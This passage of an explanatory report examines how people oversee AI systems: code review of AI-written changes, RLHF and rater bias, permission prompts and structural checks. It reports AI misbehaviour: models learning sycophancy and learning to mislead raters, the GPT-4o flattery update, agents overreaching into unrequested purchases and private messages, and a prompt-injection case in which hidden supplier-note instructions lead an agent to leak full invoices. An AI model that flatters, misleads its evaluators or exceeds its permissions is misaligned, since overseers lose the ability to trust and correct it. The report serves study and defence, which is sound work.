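For each change merged after the company set its goal, He and colleagues checked whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after others. But authors also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests they were producing more of everything. He and colleagues estimated the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, small enough to be chance. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly across the company.

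This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Yu and colleagues' results. People were looking less closely at far more AI-written code, but no obvious increase in repairs followed. AI-written changes also got no less attention than comparable ones. After adjusting for size, they received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month.

But the test is coarse. It counts only fixes by the original author and doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same code. The company may have applied its AI label more often to safe changes. AI reviewers were also checking most pull requests by then and may have caught flaws that people missed. As developers used more AI, their bug fixes increased 2.6-fold while their pull requests overall increased 1.8-fold. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They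 conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but don't rule out slower or hidden harms.

The missing account lock would be one of those hidden harms. If a flaw breaks the shop's checkout page, customers complain within the hour, so it would probably be fixed quickly and counted. Nobody complains that an account failed to lock, so that flaw could remain for years, and the change would pass as a success under a count of fixes within a week.

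### What software can settle and what needs knowledge of intent

Human reviewers don't need to answer every question about a change. An automated test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. *Static analysis* examines code without running it and looks for known kinds of mistake. A required check prevents anyone from merging a change until a condition is met, such as all tests passing. Here is how the questions about the shop's login change might be split between reviewers and these tools.

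| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Can a customer with the right password still log in? | A test |
| Does the code protect passwords with MD5? | Static analysis |
| Did the tests pass, and did the person responsible for login code approve the change? | A required check |
| Does the account lock after five wrong guesses? | A test, if someone has written one |
| Does another part of the system now limit guesses? | Someone who knows the system, perhaps with a test of the whole login process |
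| Should the shop lock accounts at all? | Someone who knows what the shop wants |

The MD5 flaw is the clearest case for using software to find flaws. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 79% of reviewers without instructions missed it, but a program that searches for the name "MD5" would have found it every time. Such a program will also raise some false alarms, because MD5 is harmless for some jobs, such as checking whether a file was accidentally damaged. Braz and colleagues add that developers often avoid security analysis tools because they find them confusing. Even so, judging one flagged line is easier than finding it among 160 lines.

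Tests can settle more, but only if someone has thought to test the right case. The login change passes every test because nobody wrote one for the sixth guess. If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, it may overlook the same thing in both. Practitioners seem aware of this. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey were less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change than for a human-written one. They were also more likely to rely on working through the critical cases themselves (55.2% for AI-written changes, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones).

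Some flaws are visible only to people who know how the rest of the product works. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the immediate problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. In the survey, 27% of those who answered said they encountered subtly incorrect code at least half the time. 40% thought this had become more common with AI, while 26% thought it had become less common.

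Newman and colleagues found that 71% of respondents agreed that they had shifted their attention to higher-level questions, such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Software can't answer those questions, so the shift makes sense if tools catch the simpler mistakes. If they don't, reviewers may be giving up the line-by-line reading that would have revealed the missing lock.

Judging intent also requires someone who knows what the intent was. When people wrote the code themselves, a reviewer could usually ask the author why two lines had been removed, but now the author may not know. In the same survey, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that practitioners wanted AI-written pull requests to come with a clear reason, a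 limited scope and a named person to maintain the code after it was merged.

One of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed often asks people who submit AI-written changes, "do we mean to do that?", and says the answer is often no. Asking this about the shop's login code would take a few seconds and could keep the account lock from being removed, but only if the reviewer first notices the two deleted lines.

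## What happens when unreliable human ratings are used to train a model?

If a reviewer fails to notice that an account lock was deleted, the flaw affects one shop. A wrong rating can affect more people, because AI companies train their models on people's ratings, and a model that learns from a mistake may repeat it to everyone who uses it. Whether that happens depends more on whether raters err in the same direction than on how many mistakes they make.

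### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first train a model to answer questions by giving it examples of good answers. Raters then see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, as the developer at the online shop did with the two memos.

Next, the developers train a second model, called the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, r. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the gap between two scores determines how often people should prefer one answer to the other:

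P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters prefer A 80% of the time, for example, A's score has to be 1.39 higher than B's.

Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. A penalty discourages the model from straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of this process:

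new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how strongly the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose that in a fifth of the comparisons, the user has stated a mistaken belief, such as that MD5 is a safe way to protect passwords. One answer corrects the user and the other agrees. In the remaining comparisons, the user has stated no belief, and one answer is better. Two groups of raters each pick the worse answer 20% of the time overall. The first group makes random mistakes at the same rate in both kinds of comparison. The second group is wrong in 5% of the ordinary comparisons but picks the agreeing answer in 80% of those with a mistaken belief.

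Before training, the model agrees with mistaken beliefs 30% of the time. If all agreeing answers get the same score, and so do all corrections, the formula gives these rates:

| Strength of training (β) | Agrees with mistaken beliefs, random slips | Agrees with mistaken beliefs, consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 3% | 87% |
| 3 | 1% | 96% |

Both groups would look equally good to a company that checked only their overall accuracy, yet training on their ratings has opposite effects.

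Random slips still shrink the gap between the two scores, so other features of an answer, such as its length, can more easily outweigh correctness. More ratings help with random slips. If five raters from the first group judged each pair independently and the majority decided, they would be right 94% of the time instead of 80%. But on mistaken beliefs, the same procedure would lower the second group's accuracy from 20% to 6%.

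Real reward models fall between these two groups. Shapira and colleagues collected questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated more and more answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. With the same reward model, this increased *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong, on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

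### Raters who favour agreement and confidence

Human ratings do contain consistent errors of this kind. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

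In another experiment, crowd workers had to choose, without looking anything up, between a helpful correction of a misconception and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. These workers didn't hold the misconception themselves, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness, and for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. However, the researchers had chosen each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic answers would probably be preferred less often.

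Confident wording misleads raters too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either assertively or hesitantly, then compared crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant answers.

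Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because good answers may sound more confident. But together with the missed errors, it suggests that training on such ratings would reward a confident tone whether or not the facts were right.

### An experiment on misleading the raters

A model might also learn to make its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

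The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and gave them three minutes per answer. They also hired ten students with programming experience to judge the programs and gave them ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
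|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, votes on general chatbot answers | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss after training. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on each question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

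*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported what was for a while a leading example of ordinary training producing a misleading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that during training the question-answering model was given only the first part of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model was given none of the story. Neither model could distinguish true arguments from false ones, so training could improve little except persuasion.

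The critics reran one of the question-answering setups with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the original pattern, in which the reward increased while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern still didn't return. The missing text can't be the only cause, and the result may also depend on the model. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The code had cut off that model's problem descriptions about a third of the time.

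Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that such cuts are common in training software and that real raters also don't have time to check long documents. The second point is fair, but a company would normally try to give its model the text that a question is about. The experiment is best read as a warning about judges who cannot check an answer, rather than as an estimate of what RLHF usually does.

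### The GPT-4o update

Stronger evidence that ratings can mislead a company came from ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

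OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the clicks, so they may account for only part of the problem.

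OpenAI's checks before release had looked good. Users in a small trial liked the new version, although some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because, like the new reward, it mainly measured whether users liked the answers. Giving the model false claims and counting how many it endorsed would have been a more independent test. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, but said it would add one and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch.

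### How much of the problem comes from ratings?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that human ratings are only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and separated warranted agreement from agreement with claims that needed correcting. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

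Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. Whether raters also favoured agreeing with users who were wrong depended heavily on who was rating and how. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. A company could therefore reduce the bias by changing whom it asks and what it asks them to judge. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that people may be especially biased when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the question's misconception.

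In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

This doesn't fully rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. Some of the example answers used in the earlier stages came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so the raters' bias may have entered that way. Preference training could also have removed sycophancy, but these models still scored between 45% and 92% after it. Still, better ratings alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

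### Replacing or helping the rater

Developers can keep the human ratings and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, subtracting the right penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief stops training from increasing sycophancy and changes training's other effects as little as possible. But the correction works only if developers can reliably detect agreement and somebody knows that the belief is false. Other methods change who makes the judgment or what they can use to make it.

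| Method | Judgment it removes | Judgment it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward that a program can verify | Is this answer correct? | Does the program check everything that matters? |
| AI feedback under written principles | Which of these two answers is better? | What should count as better, and does the AI judge apply it properly? |
| AI critique for a human rater | Where might the flaws be? | Are they real, and how serious are they? |
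| Debate between models | What is the best case for each side? | Which side is right? |

**Verifiable rewards** work for tasks such as programming and mathematics, where software can run tests or check a proof. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, which for programs meant passing every available test, about 34 per problem. The models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled evaluators far less often. The programming model that had misled people also learned from tests, but only from the two easiest for each problem. A reward computed by a program can therefore still be unreliable if nobody notices that a test is missing, as with the sixth password guess at the online shop.

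A good test for one task does not improve behaviour on another. A program that marks mathematics, for example, does not reward a model for disagreeing with someone about politics. OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, became 11.7 points more likely to agree with users' opinions during its final stage of training, which used verifiable rewards. This was a larger rise than in any other stage. A similar stage added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3. The cause is unclear, partly because this stage has no written example answers that the researchers could examine.

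With **AI feedback**, a model compares the answers using written principles, so people don't have to judge each pair. In 2023, Claude 2's reward model combined human ratings for helpfulness with AI ratings for harmlessness. A badly worded principle can bias all of an AI judge's ratings in the same direction, much like the ratings from the second group in the example.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite value.

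After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposite values. Continued training widened the gap, which was only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The effect is still small, especially since the researchers deliberately picked 20 values likely to cause trouble. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Written principles are also easier to correct than human taste, because anyone who reads the line about contentious corrections can delete it.

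**Critiques** point out possible flaws to a human rater, who still makes the judgment. For the shop's login change, a critique might point out the missing account lock, but the reviewer would still have to find out whether the lock was needed. A critique can also be wrong, and a rater who trusts it too readily has only replaced one automation bias with another. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had tested few methods of helping raters on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here.

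In a **debate**, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. This is meant to make false arguments easier to recognise, because an opponent attacks them. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate using questions from the same collection of stories that Wen and colleagues used, with judges who couldn't read the full story. Debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where a model argued for its answer without an opponent, persuasion made judgments less accurate.

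The comparison is only suggestive, because Khan's judges also had information that Wen's reward model lacked. Debate also leaves the final decision open to the biases that Hosking and colleagues found, since a judge may side with the more confident speaker. It works better for questions that have a right answer, such as whether a security advisory supports a claim, than for questions such as which of two accurate memos is more useful to the shop.

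## Does asking less often, or asking in advance, make human decisions better?

Debate changes the question a judge has to answer, and designers of AI agents have tried the same with permission prompts. Instead of asking about every command, an agent can ask someone to approve a whole plan, set rules before the work starts, or check its progress at a few well-chosen moments. It can also ask about the same action but explain what it would do. Testers who saw raw commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. So far, telling people more about the consequences has produced the most promising results, while letting them write their own rules has worked surprisingly badly.

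### Approving a plan

Claude Code can write a plan and ask the user to approve it before changing any code. At the online shop, the plan might be to install the new password library, rewrite the login code, convert the stored passwords and run the tests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people think harder about plans.

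Asking less often or in advance may improve human decisions, but people can reject a plan simply to ask for changes. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of documentation for Claude Code, users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what to change. Choosing that option therefore doesn't show whether a developer has spotted a danger or just prefers a different library. Users can also turn on planning themselves, and probably do so for work they have opinions about.

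Rejecting a plan over taste is a good use of a developer's time, because nobody else knows what the developer wants. But the 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch.

Results were less encouraging in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment that included plans known to be flawed. Its 248 participants used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The assistant, which ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for each task, and three of the six plans had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans, while the rest could only read them.

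About 13% of participants who could only read the plans distrusted the flawed ones, and about 13% distrusted the correct ones, so their sensitivity in signal detection terms was roughly zero. Both percentages are averages calculated from the published results.

Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable. When the assistant worked without help, two of the three flawed plans still produced the right result in 78% and 44% of cases. The third never did, because it put the user's two currency exchanges into one step and the assistant carried out only one. A tutorial had explained that each step could hold only one action, but at least 80% of the people who read this plan trusted it.

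Editing plans didn't reliably help. It fixed the currency task for about one person in eight, but it made the correct plans slightly worse on average. With no further supervision, the assistant set the requested alarms correctly for 95% of people who left its plan alone and 75% of those who could edit it. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. People invited to improve a plan may feel they should change it, even if it was already fine.

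An agent can also carry out a correct plan badly. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the trip right at most 6% of the time when it worked alone, and 22% or 23% of the time when people could correct each action. This matters for Claude Code because the first option on its approval screen normally accepts the plan and switches to auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing the developer approves before the agent finishes.

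### Writing rules in advance

A rule seems to avoid fatigue, since a person can decide once, while rested, and never see the prompt. Yan tested this with 113 US adults from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The user's requests called for 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for or reading the user's private messages.

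The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and people decided on the rest. People in the third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox, ran automatically.

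| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

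The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule defers the decision to a later permission prompt, which the same person has to answer. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

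This explains why the rules helped little, but not why the results were worse than with no rules. If these people had approved overreach at the same rate as the first group, they would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than that group did. Their higher approval rate therefore accounts for the whole gap.

Some of that higher rate may come from selection, because anyone firmly opposed to an action could choose "never" and would then see no prompt about it. But selection alone would leave the total amount of blocked overreach unchanged, and the total was much lower. Perhaps people who choose "ask" feel they have already been careful, though Yan's data can't show whether that's right. Participants also departed from their earlier views, approving 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take.

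In the group with model screening, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, so people were asked about every one, but they approved 142 of the 308 prompts. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the airport ride the user had asked for, so it was reasonable to ask a person. Participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but the prompts described the actions in the same words the other groups saw. Adding "you didn't ask for this" to the prompts might have led to better decisions.

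Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, whether or not the person would have welcomed it. Across the three groups, 98 of 109 people approved a request to call the airport and confirm the flight, and most users would probably be grateful for the call. It's harder to explain why 48 of 101 people let the assistant read their private messages, although no real messages were involved.

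The study was small, and part of the assignment wasn't random. After the initial recruitment, Yan added people only to the group that wrote rules, and these late additions made up 19 of its 35 members. They didn't create the effect, because without them the gap between writing rules and approving every action was 25 points. The very broad categories were a bigger limitation. "Never delete anything" would have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate file that the user had asked it to remove, so choosing "ask" for deletion was sensible. Participants' "never" rules did block 11 required actions. For private information, "never" would have stopped only overreach, but participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

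Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company that chose a design based on user satisfaction wouldn't notice the difference in protection.

Developers who write rules for coding agents tend to make the opposite mistake and allow too much. Yan's participants wrote their rules before the first prompt, when choosing "ask" was no trouble, whereas developers probably write theirs after clicking through too many prompts. Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, and found no product with a principled way to narrow it again.

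Software could write the rules instead by learning from earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data an AI assistant should share with tools such as a travel booking service. They built a model that predicted a person's choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 66.9% without a record of that person's earlier decisions.

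This accuracy measures agreement with what people chose, and people often chose badly. Participants shared data a tool didn't need 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was needed, and 38% of the time even when they correctly saw that it wasn't. Every question came with a warning that the assistant might collect unnecessary data. A model that accurately learns these decisions will overshare too, without a prompt that might make someone reconsider.

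Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Yan suggests a more cautious approach, in which the system detects a pattern of approvals and asks the user to confirm a narrow rule. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow all messages to that colleague but still be asked before messaging anyone new. Yan hasn't tested this, but it would at least settle some decisions in advance.

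### Choosing the right moment

Asking less often could also help if the remaining questions came at better times. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a mathematical model to choose those times. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip. When a result looked wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

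The model assumes that each step has a known chance of being right and that one wrong step spoils all the later ones. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the job is then

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [D + F + R + T*(m − 1)]

Here C is the time the user takes to check, D the time to find the bad step, F the time to explain the fix, and R the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j. T*(k) is the expected time remaining after step k if all later checks come at the best moments. The sum covers every step from i + 1 to j. If each step has the same chance p of being right, the chance that the first error comes at step m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). An algorithm starts from the end of the job, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find, for each i, the j that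 makes T smallest.

Suppose a job has 12 ten-second steps and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo three steps, which takes 30 seconds, but if the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110. If the agent makes its first mistake in step 11, the early check saves nothing. Long jobs often go wrong somewhere, since an agent that gets 90% of its steps right will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time.

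Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks added 4.5% when the error came late.

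The time savings are real, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure whether people catch more errors. The model assumes that anyone who checks the work will see whether it is right, but in the initial study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In the main experiment, six of every seven trials contained an error, which gave participants more reason to look closely than a developer usually has.

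Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedule with a single check at the end, not with a prompt before every action. Their checks come after the agent has acted, which is soon enough to correct a shopping cart but too late to stop a database from being erased. They suggest always requiring a check for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

Leaving the timing to users might not work well either. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they thought were easy, such as shopping, although agents often failed at those. However, each scheduled check took 38% less time than a check at the end, because people had to think about only the most recent steps. This could help with catching errors, since a tired person may be more willing to do a short check properly.

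### Explaining the consequences

An action can look harmless when the danger lies in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions that an attacker hid in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the file name is ordinary, and the agent is allowed to use the tool, so even a careful reader of that prompt would probably approve it.

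Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 people one of four types of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The d′ (sensitivity) values were calculated from the published totals.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.26 |
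| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.45 |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.60 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.77 |

People who saw the most detailed prompt could read that the attachment came from the raw invoices and would go to the auditor. They still had to decide whether sending it would break the user's instructions.

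People also refused more harmless requests as the prompts improved, so they had become somewhat more suspicious. That alone would have raised the share of harmful requests they caught from 45% to about 57%. The share rose to 76%, so they had also become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Nobody could show the same improvement for Chrome's redesigned warnings.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 8 points, but with only 20 people per group, that difference could be chance. The reorganisation made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with either version.

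The better prompts also took people about twice as long as the basic one. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take almost half an hour, and developers would soon stop reading them. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave people a reason to keep reading that they wouldn't have at work. Detailed prompts therefore make the most sense for a small number of risky actions.

Someone also has to check that the stated consequence is true. In Hossain's design, separate software tracks which files the agent used to make each new file, without relying on the agent's account. In tests, it detected 89.2% of violations. If it misses a connection between files, the prompt may be falsely reassuring. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice when the stated consequence is wrong.

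A prompt could also show whether the action is reversible. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relies on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. "Deletes 212 files, three of which have no saved copy" would be far more useful to the shop's developer than the command itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Anthropic already shows its classifier which changes Git hasn't saved, and a person could use the same information.

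If an action is easy to undo, the agent may not need to wait for an answer. Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This would suit moving an email to the trash, but not sending one.

Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to say whether they are refusing one command or the whole approach, so that the agent doesn't just try another command.

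### When a new question helps

A new question can improve a decision if it supplies facts the person didn't have, as Hossain's prompts did, or if it asks about something the person knows best. The shop's developer may not recognise a malicious command, but does know whether it's acceptable to log every customer out tonight. A plan that mentions the logout lets the developer object, whereas a list of commands might not.

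Asking less often doesn't improve decisions by itself. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules saw 40% fewer prompts than people who had to approve every action, yet they approved more of the overreach. Fewer prompts leave more time for each one, but that helps only if people use the time and the prompt contains something worth reading.

A rule set in advance helps when it settles the decision. "Never touch the live customer database" does this, and it hardly limits an agent that is working on a copy. "Ask me before you delete anything" postpones the decision until the developer is busy with something else. Before choosing to be asked, people could consider what they expect to learn by waiting. If an agent wants to delete a file, they will learn which one, and that may well change their answer. If an assistant might want to read their private messages while planning a trip, they will probably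 learn very little by waiting, and they could say no at the start.

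## Which checks can be enforced by the system so that nobody has to judge?

A rule such as "never touch the live customer database" settles a decision in advance only if the agent can't break it. Writing the rule into the agent's instructions doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. Zhong and colleagues attribute 56 of their 290 reports of file misuse partly to agents that didn't follow instructions. In 28 of these, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context during a long session. Wang and colleagues consider a written instruction "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

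Structural enforcement puts the rule somewhere the agent cannot control, such as a login system or a network. Security engineers used this approach to restrict people long before AI agents existed.

### Phishing training and security keys

A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to make the reader click a link, and often to type a password into a fake copy of a real website. Many employers train their staff to recognise such emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego's health system. For eight months, the health system sent each employee a fake phishing email about once a month. Employees in four groups saw training material if they clicked the link, while those in a control group saw only an error page.

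The trained employees' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. About 10% of employees had clicked at least once by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth, so an attacker who keeps trying can expect to get most of the staff to click at least once.

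The training had a small effect partly because people hardly looked at it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Better training might help somewhat if employers could get people to finish it.

Users don't have to recognise a fake login page if they log in with a *security key*, a small device that holds a separate secret for each website. When someone registers the key with a bank, the key creates a secret tied to the bank's web address and gives the bank a matching code for checking signatures. At each login, the bank sends a random number, and the browser passes it to the key along with the address of the site it is actually connected to. The key signs the number only if it holds a secret for that address. It has no secret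 for a fake site with a slightly different address, so the attacker can't get a working login even if the user believes the site is real.

Ho and colleagues didn't test security keys, and keys wouldn't stop anyone from clicking on the vacation email. Some of the fake emails also imitated attacks that install malicious software, which a key doesn't prevent. And if the bank lets people who have lost their key log in with a password and a texted code, an attacker can ask for those instead, so requiring keys protects accounts only as well as that fallback does.

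### Removing the button from a browser warning

Google's redesigned SSL warning persuaded more people to turn back, but they could still click through. A website's owner can take that option away with a rule called HTTP Strict Transport Security. The site sends the browser one extra line:

```
Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000
```

The number is a year in seconds, and for that long the browser uses only encrypted connections to the site. If it can't confirm that it has reached the real site, it shows an error page with no button for continuing. The rule doesn't protect the first visit, because the browser hasn't yet received the line, so browsers also come with a built-in list of sites where the rule applies from the start.

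The strict rule doesn't prevent the configuration mistakes behind most SSL warnings, but it gives site owners a strong reason to avoid them. If a bank lets its certificate expire, its customers can't get in until the bank fixes it. A recipe site can leave the rule off. The owner, who knows how the server should behave, decides once whether to use the rule, and when it is on, visitors no longer have to guess whether a warning is real.

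### Limiting what an agent can reach

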